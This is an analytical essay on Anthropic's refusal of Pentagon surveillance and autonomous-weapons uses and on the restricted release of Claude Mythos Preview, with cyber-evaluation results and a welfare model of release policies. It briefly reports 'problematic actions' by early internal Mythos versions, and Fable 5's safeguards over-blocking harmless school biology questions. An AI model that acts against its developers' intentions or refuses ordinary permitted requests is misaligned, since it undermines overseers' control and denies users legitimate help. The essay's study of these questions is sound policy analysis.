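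Keeping a person in charge may not be enough to make an unreliable system safe. People who work with automated systems tend to defer to them, which researchers call automation bias. The Internet Governance Project warned that human judgement would play a smaller part in practice as the terms of use became looser, even if official policy still required it. This supports a precise contract, whoever writes it.

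Anthropic objected to mass surveillance even by AI that makes no errors. The company argued that AI makes possible a kind of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. A government agency can lawfully buy location records from phone apps and browsing histories from data brokers. Until recently, it needed many analysts to combine these into an account of one person's life, and could not do so for everyone. AI removes much of that obstacle. According to the Internet Governance Project, Anthropic asked for contract language prohibiting the bulk collection of Americans' publicly available information, and the Pentagon refused.

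The government replies that "lawful" already sets the limit, and that if the law is out of date, Congress should change it and companies should not add their own rules in the meantime. This is a fair point about who should make general rules. It is a less convincing reason why a particular company must take part, because a supplier may decline to assist with many lawful activities.

### Complicity

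Someone can also refuse because they do not want to take part in a wrong, whether or not their refusal prevents it. The American Institute of Architects took this position in 2020, when it forbade members to design execution chambers or cells for long-term solitary confinement. According to Prospect, the ban followed a campaign that began in 2003. Opponents of such refusals argue that if the state is going to build the cells anyway, a humane architect should design them to reduce the harm, because otherwise someone less concerned with human rights will.

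Prospect describes the same conflict in AI. Chelsea Barabas, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was working with a team that hoped to improve the algorithms advising judges on which defendants to release before trial. Community organisers persuaded her that even a better algorithm would support an unjust system. The team refused the project and used the same skills to build a tool that estimated the risk that a judge would unlawfully deprive someone of liberty.

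The harm-reduction reply is strongest when the person who stays can make the result less harmful, and weakest when the purpose itself is wrong. Someone who rejects execution will not accept an execution chamber however it is designed, and someone who believes that mass surveillance violates fundamental rights will not accept a more accurate version of it. But greater accuracy could answer Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons, so the argument from complicity is much weaker support for that limit.

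Anthropic also accepted a great deal of involvement in war. It allowed offensive cyber operations and took pride in being the first leading AI company on the government's classified networks. The Internet Governance Project reported that the military used Claude in its attack on Iran on 28 February, the day after Trump's ban. A commenter outside the United States pointed out on the Effective Altruism Forum that the company's limit on surveillance protected only Americans. If mass surveillance violates a fundamental right, it is hard to see why that right should depend on citizenship. A US company may know American law better and have more standing to object at home, but these are only practical reasons for limiting the protection to Americans.

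### Whether a company may override elected officials

Hegseth's main complaint was that Anthropic wanted a veto over military operations. The America First Policy Institute, which backed the government in the Washington case, makes a more careful version of this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. It holds that decisions about war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a supplier that can withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage.

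Anthropic agreed that the military makes military decisions and said it had never objected to a particular operation. Its reply depends on the difference between deciding what the government may do and deciding what one's own company will help with. A company that refuses to sell leaves the government free to do the same thing with another supplier or its own engineers. Hegseth had said he had many other vendors, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that Anthropic was seizing a veto.

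That reply is weaker the more the government depends on one company. If Claude is built into classified systems and no rival can replace it for six months, Anthropic's terms do constrain an elected government during that time. This is a good reason for the Pentagon to avoid depending on Anthropic, and perhaps to buy elsewhere from the start. It doesn't justify forbidding contractors to buy Claude for purposes unrelated to the military.

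Elected officials also disagreed with one another. Senator Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that oversees defence spending, called both limits "commonsense policies" in his office's *Ranking Member Coons statement on Pentagon–Anthropic dispute* (2026). Congress had not voted to require the two uses that Anthropic refused, so the company was resisting a contract demand from an executive department, not a law. Its refusal would have been harder to defend if Congress had passed such a law. The US government has at other times asked developers to restrict a model, so deferring to elected officials does not always mean allowing wider use.

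The dispute also affects other suppliers. In October, 17 former national security officials told the appeals court that companies could not keep safety promises if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked might lead to a supply chain designation (reported in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). A developer that fears such a designation may drop its limits or never propose them, and officials would then lose a source of warnings about how a model fails.

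### Less careful suppliers and lost influence

Hegseth's remark about other vendors also supports a practical objection to refusing. If another company will do the work, Anthropic's refusal may prevent nothing, and if that company's model is less reliable, people may be worse off. Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum noted that OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon shortly after the government punished Anthropic. One of them thought this undermined the idea that an ethical company could lead the industry by example. The Internet Governance Project concluded that a more accommodating competitor can immediately undercut a company that refuses certain uses of its AI.

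The more easily the government can replace Anthropic with another supplier, the less Anthropic's refusal interferes with elected officials, but the less surveillance or autonomous killing it prevents. A company therefore cannot easily claim both that its refusal leaves the government free to act and that it protects the public from what the government would do.

Replacing Claude seems to have been difficult. Hegseth allowed six months, his department kept negotiating after the ban, and by August the government was discussing work with Anthropic on a newer model. Anthropic's refusal may therefore have delayed or complicated the uses it opposed, but there is no public evidence that it stopped any. The refusal may also have influenced people at rival companies. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation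 Clearinghouse. With facial recognition, three large companies acted within days of each other, which made it less likely that one would take over another's customers, although specialist suppliers remained.

Critics can add that a company loses its influence when it leaves. While Anthropic was a supplier, it could argue about contract wording with a senior official and explain where Claude was likely to fail. A company that accepted Hegseth's clause might have kept that access and used it to discourage reckless projects.

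But Anthropic had already tried to influence the military while working with it. It had supplied the military for well over a year, dropped most of its restrictions and spent months negotiating over the remaining two. The company said the compromise wording it received came with legal language that would have let the department disregard the safeguards at will. If Anthropic had accepted a clause permitting every lawful use, it would have had little left to bargain with, because its influence had depended largely on the possibility that it would refuse. It also could not see how the military used Claude Gov, so it might not have known when to object.

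Anthropic's refusal on autonomous weapons seems justified given what it knew about its own model, although it should have published more of its evidence. Its refusal on surveillance depends on a judgement about rights that reasonable people can reject, but a company may decline to help with what it sincerely believes violates rights, as long as the government can seek help elsewhere. These conclusions hold even if the refusals did not prevent the harm.

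### Refusal as a decision or as disengagement

Writers on AI in schools and daily life have also debated whether refusing AI is a reasoned position. They discuss people who decline to use it rather than companies that decline to supply it, so their arguments apply only partly to Anthropic or Microsoft.

*Refusing Educational Technology*, by Shah, Stroupe and colleagues, defines refusal as blocking a technology's entry when one can reasonably expect it to do more harm than good. This does not mean rejecting every technology in advance. A teacher might teach pupils that not using a technology is a legitimate choice, or, when ordered to attend a company's training, first investigate whether the product solves a real problem. A school superintendent might run a small trial before signing a long contract. The paper criticises people who list a technology's harms and then recommend it anyway, because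 their criticism never affects the decision.

Cristopher Moore and C. Brandon Ogbunu worry that people who refuse to use AI will stop learning about it. In Undark's *Abstinence From AI Is Not the Answer*, they argue that ignoring AI won't make it go away and will leave people less able to judge it or resist manipulation. They compare total refusal to abstinence-only sex education, which studies have found ineffective or even counterproductive in preventing teenage pregnancy. They want critics to learn how the systems work, test them and help decide "when, where, how, and if" to use them.

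The two essays disagree less than their titles suggest. Moore and Ogbunu accept that people may decide not to use AI in some places, and Shah and colleagues accept that total refusal is impractical for many. Both object to deciding without examining the technology. They differ mainly in their starting point. Shah and colleagues would require proof that a new technology is worth using before it enters a school, while Moore and Ogbunu worry more about communities that go without tools the privileged already use.

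Suppliers are harder to accuse of disengagement, because they have usually built and tested the system they refuse to sell. But they can still refuse without thinking, or keep refusing out of habit. To guard against this, suppliers can ask one of the questions Shah and colleagues suggest, which is what evidence, and how much of it, would show that refusal is no longer the best option. Microsoft named a national law as its condition. Anthropic's argument about autonomous weapons implies a standard of reliability, though the company did not say how reliable a model would have to be. Amazon first paused for a year, then extended the pause without an end date. IBM named no condition, and outsiders have argued since 2023 about whether its work for the Home Office broke its promise.

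## Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

On 24 February 2026, the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum, Anthropic's staff began using an early version of a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. On 7 April, the company announced the model and said it would not offer it to the public, mainly because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. About 50 organisations received access so that they could repair important software first. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards against hacking, to everyone. It limited Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to selected users.

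### How Anthropic reached the decision

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports that early signs in training suggested the model would be very capable. Before employees used it widely, Anthropic spent 24 hours reviewing its alignment, that is, whether it behaved as its developers intended. This was the company's first such review, and its purpose was to make sure the model would not damage Anthropic's internal systems.

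The model passed its one-day review, but a review that short could not catch everything. Anthropic later described a few problematic actions by early internal versions. It also admitted that late in testing it had found oversights that could have led it to underestimate what the model could do.

Tests after February showed that Mythos Preview could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. It could also write exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to break in. Anthropic limited access because of these results.

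According to a footnote in the system card, the decision did not stem from the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's frontier safety framework. Under that policy, Anthropic assessed four dangers: known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, models that act against their developers' intentions, and AI that greatly speeds up research. It concluded that catastrophic risk remained low, and it expected the risk from new weapons to stay low even if everyone could use the model.

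Hacking was not among the four. The policy uses "catastrophic" only for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems. Under a separate framework that Anthropic uses for legal compliance, a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage also counts as catastrophic. A large cyberattack could plausibly do that much harm and still fall short of the policy's definition.

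Anthropic therefore relied on its own judgement of the hacking results rather than a published threshold. It withheld more than its rules required, which is some evidence of sincerity. But outsiders had no threshold against which to check the model, and Anthropic could lift the restriction as freely as it had imposed it. The footnote also shows a gap in the policy, which would have allowed Anthropic to release a model it considered too dangerous to release.

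### Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave outsiders access through a programme for defending software (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). Its launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access.

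The terms allowed only cybersecurity work. Partners could search their own code and open-source code for flaws, protect the devices on their networks, and stage attacks on their own systems to find weaknesses.

Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. The credits presumably cost Anthropic less than their face value, since partners spend them on its own product. They may also have won Anthropic paying customers, because partners who used up their credits would pay $25 per million tokens (pieces of words) sent to the model and $125 per million it generated.

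Anthropic did not plan to ever make Mythos Preview generally available, but it hoped to release models of similar ability. It said it first needed better safeguards to detect and block the most dangerous outputs, which it planned to refine on a less risky model in its Opus series. It did not give a date or specify a test that the safeguards had to pass, but it promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned from the project.

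### The evidence of danger

Anthropic reported that within a few weeks Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws that the developers did not know about. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the software developer Willison (2026) traced the fix in OpenBSD's public records and confirmed that the surrounding code was that old.

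The model differed most from its predecessors in writing exploits. Willison cites an experiment in which Anthropic had its models try to exploit flaws in the Firefox browser that had already been fixed. Claude Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181.

Outsiders could not check most of the other findings, because Anthropic withheld the details of unrepaired flaws to avoid helping attackers. In April, it instead published a cryptographic hash of the details of many flaws. A hash is a short code that is computed from a text but does not reveal it. Once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can confirm that they match the hash. A match will prove that Anthropic had the details in April, but it will not show how serious the flaws were.

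The best independent evidence came from the AI Security Institute, a British government body. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded at 73 percent of expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

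The simulated network had no staff defending it, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but could not say how it would perform against well-defended ones. The model also failed to finish a second simulation, built around industrial equipment. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that in May a newer version finished the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10.

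### What the restricted period achieved

When Anthropic announced the model, 99 percent of the flaws the model had found still needed repair, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Anthropic published its first results 45 days later, on 22 May, in an update to *Project Glasswing* (2026). The partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their software, but Anthropic did not say how many they had repaired. Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6.

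Anthropic gave more detail about its own search of over 1,000 open-source projects.

| Flaws of high or critical severity in open-source software | Number by 22 May |
|---|---|
| Found, by the model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Real, among those checked | 1,587 |
| Real and of high or critical severity, among those checked | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
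| Patched | 75 |

The reported flaws include some that Anthropic sent to maintainers unchecked, at their request. If the unchecked findings prove real and serious as often as the checked ones, the model had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws. Maintainers had patched about 2 percent of that number.

Anthropic offered three explanations for the low number of patches. Maintainers usually have 90 days to fix a flaw before its details become public, and most of that time remained. Some maintainers had probably released patches without announcing them. Maintainers were also overworked, and several had asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. Serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch.

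Finding flaws was therefore no longer the slow part of the work, which weakens the case for giving defenders the strongest model first. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers used the public model Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in their own code. Anthropic did not say how severe those flaws were, and companies can patch their own code faster than volunteers can patch open-source software. Still, the comparison suggests that defenders needed people to check and install patches at least as much as they needed Mythos Preview.

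Many maintainers received the model's findings but had no access to the model itself. Anthropic had invited them to apply, but acceptance did not guarantee access. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, signed a contract and waited for weeks. Anthropic's side then told him of a "hiccup", and he was eventually offered help from someone else, according to an excerpt from his post on bubbles.town. Partners could use Mythos Preview to write patches as well as to find flaws, so a maintainer outside the programme could be given more flaws to fix without the tool that would have made fixing them easier.

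### The objection that the danger was marketing

Stenberg (2026), who became one of the best-known sceptics, reported in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that the model had found a single flaw in curl. He concluded that the excitement about the model was "primarily marketing". The security writer Bruce Schneier had also called it hype. Critics had said much the same about GPT-2 in 2019.

The curl result is real evidence, because Stenberg knows the code and had expected a long list of flaws. But curl is unusual. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay by a security tester, points out that curl is among the most thoroughly examined open-source projects and gives attackers relatively few ways in. Other AI tools had already found a dozen or more flaws in it before Mythos Preview, and those may have been the easier ones to find. Firefox is far more complicated, and Mythos Preview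 found 271 of the 423 security flaws that Mozilla fixed there in April.

Anthropic answered the charge mainly by citing other organisations, including Mozilla and the AI Security Institute. Mozilla's figure is a count of repairs, which took its engineers time, so it is hard to dismiss as publicity. The institute reported the model's limits as well as its successes. Together, this evidence shows that the model's ability was real, even if Anthropic also benefited from the attention.

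Willison thought that calling a model too dangerous to release was a great way to create excitement, but that the caution was probably warranted. Both points seem right. The announcement named famous partners and presented record test scores, and Anthropic planned to sell access later. But a company interested only in publicity would have had little reason to publish a system card of more than 240 pages and disclose in a footnote that its own policy did not require the restriction.

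### The objection that other models could find the same flaws

If attackers already had equally good tools, restricting Mythos Preview would protect nobody. The test that sceptics cited most often came from AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and repairing software flaws. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE's founder, Fort, isolated the relevant code for two of the flaws that Anthropic had publicised and gave it to eight small or cheap models, most of them open-weight.

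All eight models spotted the flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system. Only one, OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model, fully explained the subtler flaw in OpenBSD. Fort concluded that cheap models were good enough for much of the search, and that the software and expertise surrounding a model mattered more than the model.

However, Fort's test did not require the models to search for the flawed code. A large program can have hundreds of thousands of files, and Fort gave the models only the function (a short, self-contained piece of code) that contained the flaw. For OpenBSD, he also hinted at the kind of error to look for. On 9 April, after a reader's challenge, Fort then showed the models the repaired FreeBSD code. He tested six models three times each. One correctly called the code safe every time, and three never did. A tool that reports flaws in sound code would overwhelm maintainers with false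 alarms.

Fort stated these limits himself. He also acknowledged that none of the models had built or run an exploit, and that Mythos Preview was almost certainly outstanding. Some people who quoted the test left out these qualifications.

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) made the task more realistic. Semgrep, which also sells code-scanning tools, asked five public models to find the same two flaws in whole files. Each model had eight attempts at each flaw, and none of the 80 attempts earned full marks, although GPT-5.4 came close twice. When Semgrep showed the models only the function containing the flaw, the three closed models recognised the FreeBSD flaw every time, but the results for the OpenBSD flaw were mixed.

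Even this test was easier than searching a whole program, since the models knew which file to read. But it may underestimate what a skilled team could do, because Semgrep gave the models a simple instruction and little supporting software. AISLE later built a system that found the FreeBSD flaw with cheap models, but did not claim to have found the one in OpenBSD. In the comments on *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, Fort objected that critics were confusing his small experiments with AISLE's full product, which he said had matched and sometimes surpassed Mythos Preview on software that had already been closely examined. AISLE credits that product with finding five flaws in curl.

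The other possible substitute was OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already on general sale. Schneier (2026) noted on 13 May, in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, that the AI Security Institute had found the two models comparable. The same day, the institute reported that the newer version of Mythos Preview had outperformed GPT-5.5.

The security tester argues that such comparisons mostly measure breaking into networks or working with known flaws, and that Mythos Preview's real lead was in finding and exploiting new ones. On ExploitBench, a test using flaws in the software that runs code in Google's Chrome browser, Mythos Preview achieved the most serious kind of takeover for 16 to 18 of 41 flaws, compared with one or two for GPT-5.5. But GPT-5.5 was much cheaper to run and probably the better choice for most security work.

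Nearly everyone who supplied this evidence had a stake in what it showed. AISLE gains if customers believe they do not need Mythos Preview, and the essay reports that Schneier advises AISLE. Anthropic supported the development of ExploitBench. The AI Security Institute had no product to sell, but its tests did not measure the ability Anthropic worried about most.

The marginal risk in April therefore seems to have depended on the attacker. A skilled team with good supporting software could already use cheap models to find some of the simpler flaws, so withholding Mythos Preview denied it relatively little. An attacker without that skill had no public model that could reliably turn a newly found flaw into a working exploit. On that evidence, restricting access for a few months was reasonable, particularly with so many flaws unrepaired. The restriction was less useful by mid-May, when GPT-5.5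 offered similar help with attacks on networks.

Anthropic accepted part of the objection in its May update, conceding that many public models could find large numbers of flaws. But it maintained that they could not find the most sophisticated flaws or exploit them as well as Mythos Preview could. In June, it said it expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. On this view, the restriction was meant to give defenders some time, and they needed to hurry because similar models were coming.

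### The objection that Anthropic lacked computing capacity

Some critics suspected that Anthropic lacked the computing power to run Mythos Preview for everyone. According to AI Directory's summary of a *Financial Times* article, Schneier said that the company was already struggling to meet demand and might not have been able to share the model more widely. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits* reported that White House officials opposed a plan to give about 70 more companies access, partly for security and partly because they believed Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors.

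An Anthropic spokesperson replied, "Compute is not a constraint" (Axios, *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, 2026). Outsiders could not verify this, and a company has commercial reasons not to admit a shortage.

Anthropic's later conduct is more informative about whether it had enough capacity. On 2 June it admitted about 150 more organisations, roughly twice the number the White House had opposed admitting, and a week later it offered Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Either it already had enough capacity or it found more within two months. But it charged twice as much for Fable 5 as for its Opus models, which would have limited demand.

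A shortage of computing capacity would not by itself explain the terms of Project Glasswing. A company that was only short of computers could have sold access to the highest bidders for any purpose, but Anthropic chose organisations that maintain critical software and restricted them to security work. Limited capacity may have made the decision easier and perhaps affected how many partners Anthropic accepted, but that would not weaken the security case for the restriction.

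### The objection that large firms gained an advantage

Most of the launch partners were among the largest companies in technology and finance. They could repair their products months before smaller rivals had the same help. The *Financial Times* article also raised the possibility that a company could advertise its products as "Mythos-vetted", and that AI developers might use scarcity to pick their most profitable customers.

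Anthropic's defence was that these organisations' software protects many other people. When Anthropic added the 150 organisations in June, its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new group came from more than 15 countries and included suppliers of power, water and health care. If a developer can safely admit only a few users, it is sensible to choose those whose repairs protect the most people, which will tend to favour large firms.

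Limiting partners to security work also reduced their advantage, since they could not use the model to design products or write ordinary software. Anthropic's own staff, who had been using Mythos Preview since February, had no such limit, and the company was monitoring how much the model contributed to AI research. Anthropic probably gained more from the restriction than any partner did.

The objection is stronger when it concerns those without access. Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need the most advanced security tools, but only about 200 organisations had Mythos Preview after the expansion. A company without access depended on its suppliers to find flaws and on its own staff to install the patches. Anthropic offered such companies its public models and, on request, the supporting tools that partners had used with Mythos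 Preview. It also chose every partner itself, although it had suggested at the launch that an independent body might eventually take over such work.

### What had changed by 9 June

On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it still needed "highly robust safeguards", which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. Seven days later it released Fable 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reports that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. When a user asks Fable 5 for certain kinds of help with hacking, biology or chemistry, the system passes the request to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, with some of these safeguards lifted, to organisations that already had Mythos Preview.

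Anthropic was presumably already testing strong safeguards when it wrote the earlier post, since it could hardly have invented them in a week. It had also said in that post that safeguards needed to be both strong and precise, but Fable 5's safeguards were less precise than users wanted. Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" and that some legitimate scientific and security work would go to the weaker model. Users soon complained that Fable 5 treated harmless school biology questions as dangerous, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s Mythos Safeguards Stoke Fears of a Permanent Underclass*.

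Anthropic therefore seems to have released the model sooner by accepting more wrongly blocked requests. This is reasonable for a hosted model because the company can adjust the safeguards later, and the public got most of the benefits in the meantime. A crude filter would have been possible in April, but the company had planned to try its safeguards on an Opus model first, and an April release would have given attackers the model while nearly all the flaws it had found were still unpatched.

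Fable 5 also hands over requests that look like distillation, which means training another model on its answers. This safeguard can stop someone from copying dangerous abilities into a model without safeguards, but it also hinders competitors, much as DeepMind's licence for AlphaFold 3 did, so it may serve a purpose other than safety.

The release revived the charge of hype. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* raised the cynics' question of why Anthropic would release Fable at all if Mythos was so dangerous. Anthropic can answer that it withheld the dangerous function and released the rest, but that answer depends on how well the safeguards resist attempts to get around them. Anthropic had its own staff and outside attackers test this before the release, but Penn's account to Axios did not include a failure rate. The strength of the safeguards also matters more than it did in April,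 because in a recent test Mythos needed only 31 minutes to write an exploit for a publicly known Windows flaw. Anyone who defeated the safeguards could attack computers whose owners had not yet installed the latest patch.

The US government later ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models, but by October the company was widening access again. On 6 October it split its Cyber Verification Program, through which security professionals apply to use its models with fewer safeguards, into three tiers. Members of Project Glasswing moved to a tier called Specialized Access, and all three tiers included a newer model, Mythos 5.1. The restricted release, which began in April as a head start for defenders, had become a permanent system in which more people could apply for access but Anthropic still decided who qualified.

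## A model of whom withholding delays

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to give defenders time to repair software before attackers had a comparable tool. How much time a restriction gains depends on how soon each side could get such a tool from someone else. In July 2026 Commey published a mathematical model of this problem that compares the benefits and harms to society of four ways of releasing a dual-use AI system. Because the model's numbers are assumptions, its results can show which facts a release decision depends on, but not whether any real decision was right.

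### The policies and the people they affect

Commey supposes that a laboratory has already built the AI and must choose one of four policies:

- Controlled access: the laboratory hosts the AI and decides who may use it.
- A defender-first window: selected defenders get the AI immediately, and the laboratory publishes the weights, with safeguards, after a set time.
- Safeguarded open weights: the laboratory publishes the weights at once, with default safeguards that a skilled user can remove.
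- Minimally restricted open weights: the laboratory publishes the weights at once with few safeguards.

The effect of each policy depends on what alternatives three groups have. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal weights, train a copy on a hosted system's answers, buy access through intermediaries or use a foreign competitor's release. Opportunistic attackers have few such options and mostly use what is easy to get. Defenders, including the many organisations and volunteers who maintain software, often lack alternatives too.

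For each policy, Commey adds up the benefits of wider use over time and subtracts the harm from attacks. Commey also subtracts a one-time loss for open weights, because nobody can recall them. Harm rises disproportionately with the gap between what sophisticated attackers and defenders can do. Commey counts opportunistic misuse separately. At the discount rate of 0.35, benefits and harms a year away count about 70 percent as much as today's.

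In the model's baseline, defensive reach is 1 for open weights, 0.48 during a defender-first window and 0.18 under controlled access. Defensive reach reflects how many defenders take part and how varied they are. But controlled access allows only 4 percent as much opportunistic misuse as minimally restricted weights. Default safeguards deter 62 percent of that misuse and make defenders 13 percent less effective.

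### Who gets a substitute first

Under controlled access, defenders and sophisticated attackers each look for a substitute that is good enough for their purpose. Commey gives each group a constant rate, λ, so its chance of finding a substitute in the next week is the same however long it has been looking. The average wait is 1/λ years. At the baseline, sophisticated attackers have a rate of 0.95 per year and wait about 1.05 years, while defenders have a rate of 0.70 and wait about 1.43 years.

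With a discount rate ρ, a group has the capability for a fraction λ/(λ + ρ) of discounted time. This is 0.95/(0.95 + 0.35), or 73 percent, for the attackers and 67 percent for the defenders. The fraction rises with λ, so restriction gives sophisticated attackers an average advantage in access exactly when they find substitutes faster than defenders. At the baseline rates, defenders would still find a substitute first 42 percent of the time.

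After a year of restriction, the attackers would have a 61 percent chance of holding a substitute and the defenders a 50 percent chance. Publishing the weights removes the attackers' advantage if everyone can use them immediately, because both chances rise to 100 percent. The attackers gain 39 percentage points and the defenders gain 50. If the AI is equally useful to both, the group that is slower to find substitutes therefore gains more from release.

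### Why faster attackers do not settle the choice

Release still adds to attackers' capability, and they may be able to do more with the AI than defenders can. In one of Commey's examples, attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, at rates of 2 and 0.5 per year, but the AI is five times as useful to attackers. After a year, release adds 5 × e^(−2), or 0.68 units of capability, to the attackers and e^(−0.5), or 0.61 units, to the defenders.

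Opportunistic attackers may gain the most from a release. If they had almost no chance of finding a substitute, nearly all the capability they get from the system is new to them. A restriction that barely delays an intelligence agency can therefore still stop many less skilled criminals.

Commey also calculated how fast sophisticated attackers must be before release becomes the better policy, using a simpler version in which harm is proportional to capability. Under open release their rate makes no difference, because they have the AI anyway. Under controlled access, the harm they do increases with their rate. Controlled access therefore becomes less attractive as they get faster, and it may become worse than release at the rate

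λ* = ρθ/(1 − θ)

Here θ is the share of the sophisticated attackers' harm that the other effects of release do not offset. Suppose wider benefits and better defence, minus opportunistic misuse and irreversible losses, would offset a quarter of that harm. Then θ is 0.75 and the threshold is 0.35 × 3, or 1.05 a year. Controlled access is better if sophisticated attackers need more than about 11 months on average to find a substitute; otherwise, release is better.

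There may be no threshold. If the other effects of release are harmful on balance, controlled access is better even when a hostile state already has an equivalent AI. If those effects are good enough to outweigh all the harm sophisticated attackers would do, release is better even when those attackers have no other source of an equivalent AI.

Where the AI is hosted matters as well as who has it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that policies which only restrict access to open-weight models may reduce visibility without reducing risk in proportion. If people a developer turns away find a substitute elsewhere, the developer can no longer see what they do. The argument does not apply to people who find no substitute, so its strength depends on the same unknown rates of substitution.

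### The chance that protection arrives in time

A defender-first window gives a defender a head start only if the defender finishes deploying protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Let μ be the rate at which selected defenders deploy protection, λ the rate at which sophisticated attackers find a substitute, and τ the length of the window in years.

The defender and the attackers are in a race. With constant rates, the defender finishes first with probability μ/(μ + λ). The chance that neither has finished by the end of the window is e^(−(μ + λ)τ), so the chance that someone has is 1 minus that. In this kind of race, how long the winner takes reveals nothing about who won, which means that the probabilities can simply be multiplied:

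chance of protection in time = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

In Commey's example, μ is 0.5, λ is 4 and the window lasts one year. Defenders therefore need two years on average and attackers three months. The chance that defenders finish first within the window is 0.111 × 0.989, or about 11 percent. A longer window would hardly help, because attackers usually finish first.

The baseline rates are more favourable, with μ at 2.5 and λ at 0.95. At these rates, a nine-week window gives 0.725 × 0.449, or about 32.5 percent. Nine weeks is also how long Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview before offering the public a model of the same class. But Commey chose the rates for illustration, so the result does not measure how well Project Glasswing or any other release worked.

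| Length of window | Slow defenders, fast attackers (μ = 0.5, λ = 4) | Baseline rates (μ = 2.5, λ = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| Nine weeks | 6% | 32.5% |
| Six months | 10% | 60% |
| One year | 11% | 70% |
| No end | 11% | 72% |

In a short window, the defenders' speed matters most. Doubling their baseline rate raises the nine-week chance of success from 32.5 to 54 percent, while halving the attackers' rate raises it only to 34 percent. Attackers have just a 15 percent chance of finding a substitute in nine weeks, so most failures happen because the defenders have not finished. Anthropic's figures showed few patches for many reported flaws, which suggests that slow deployment is also a problem in practice.

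The formula describes one typical deployment. Commey doesn't account for patches that don't work or for selected defenders who leak the AI. A high chance of success would also matter little if the developer had admitted only a few of the organisations that needed protection.

*The Oracle's Gambit* favours a defender-first window much more consistently. The researchers studied four successive steps from one AI model to a stronger one, and drew 150 sets of capability estimates for each. A window was the best policy in 80 to 95 percent of the draws. They calculated that defenders should have sole access to Mythos Preview for about 168 days, but warned that the conversion to calendar time was approximate.

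Much of the difference comes from the assumption in *The Oracle's Gambit* that attackers stay a generation behind until the public release, and so cannot find a substitute during the window. Under Commey's formula, a 168-day window has a 58 percent chance of success at the baseline rates, but 37 percent if attackers take three months on average to find a substitute and defenders stay at the baseline. The capability estimates in *The Oracle's Gambit* are also uncertain, because they came from GPT-5.1, a language model, answering as five kinds of security specialist.

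### Which policy did best in the simulation

Commey compared all four policies at 2,048 settings of thirteen inputs, spread evenly through chosen ranges, and recorded which policy produced the highest welfare at each setting. The inputs included the speed of each group, the amount of opportunistic misuse, the strength of safeguards and the losses from irreversible release. Two further simulations used narrower and wider ranges.

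| Policy | Welfare at the baseline | Best policy, main ranges | Best policy, wide ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded open weights | −1.112 | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defender-first window | −1.067 | 31.3% | About 24% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | −1.955 | 6.8% | 10.6% |

The welfare figures have no natural unit, so they are useful only for comparison. At the baseline, a defender-first window is slightly better than safeguarded open weights. Its best length is 1.72 years, but Commey capped the window at two years and warned against reading the result as a recommendation. The best window can be long even when the head start is unlikely to improve further, because waiting also postpones opportunistic misuse and irreversible losses.

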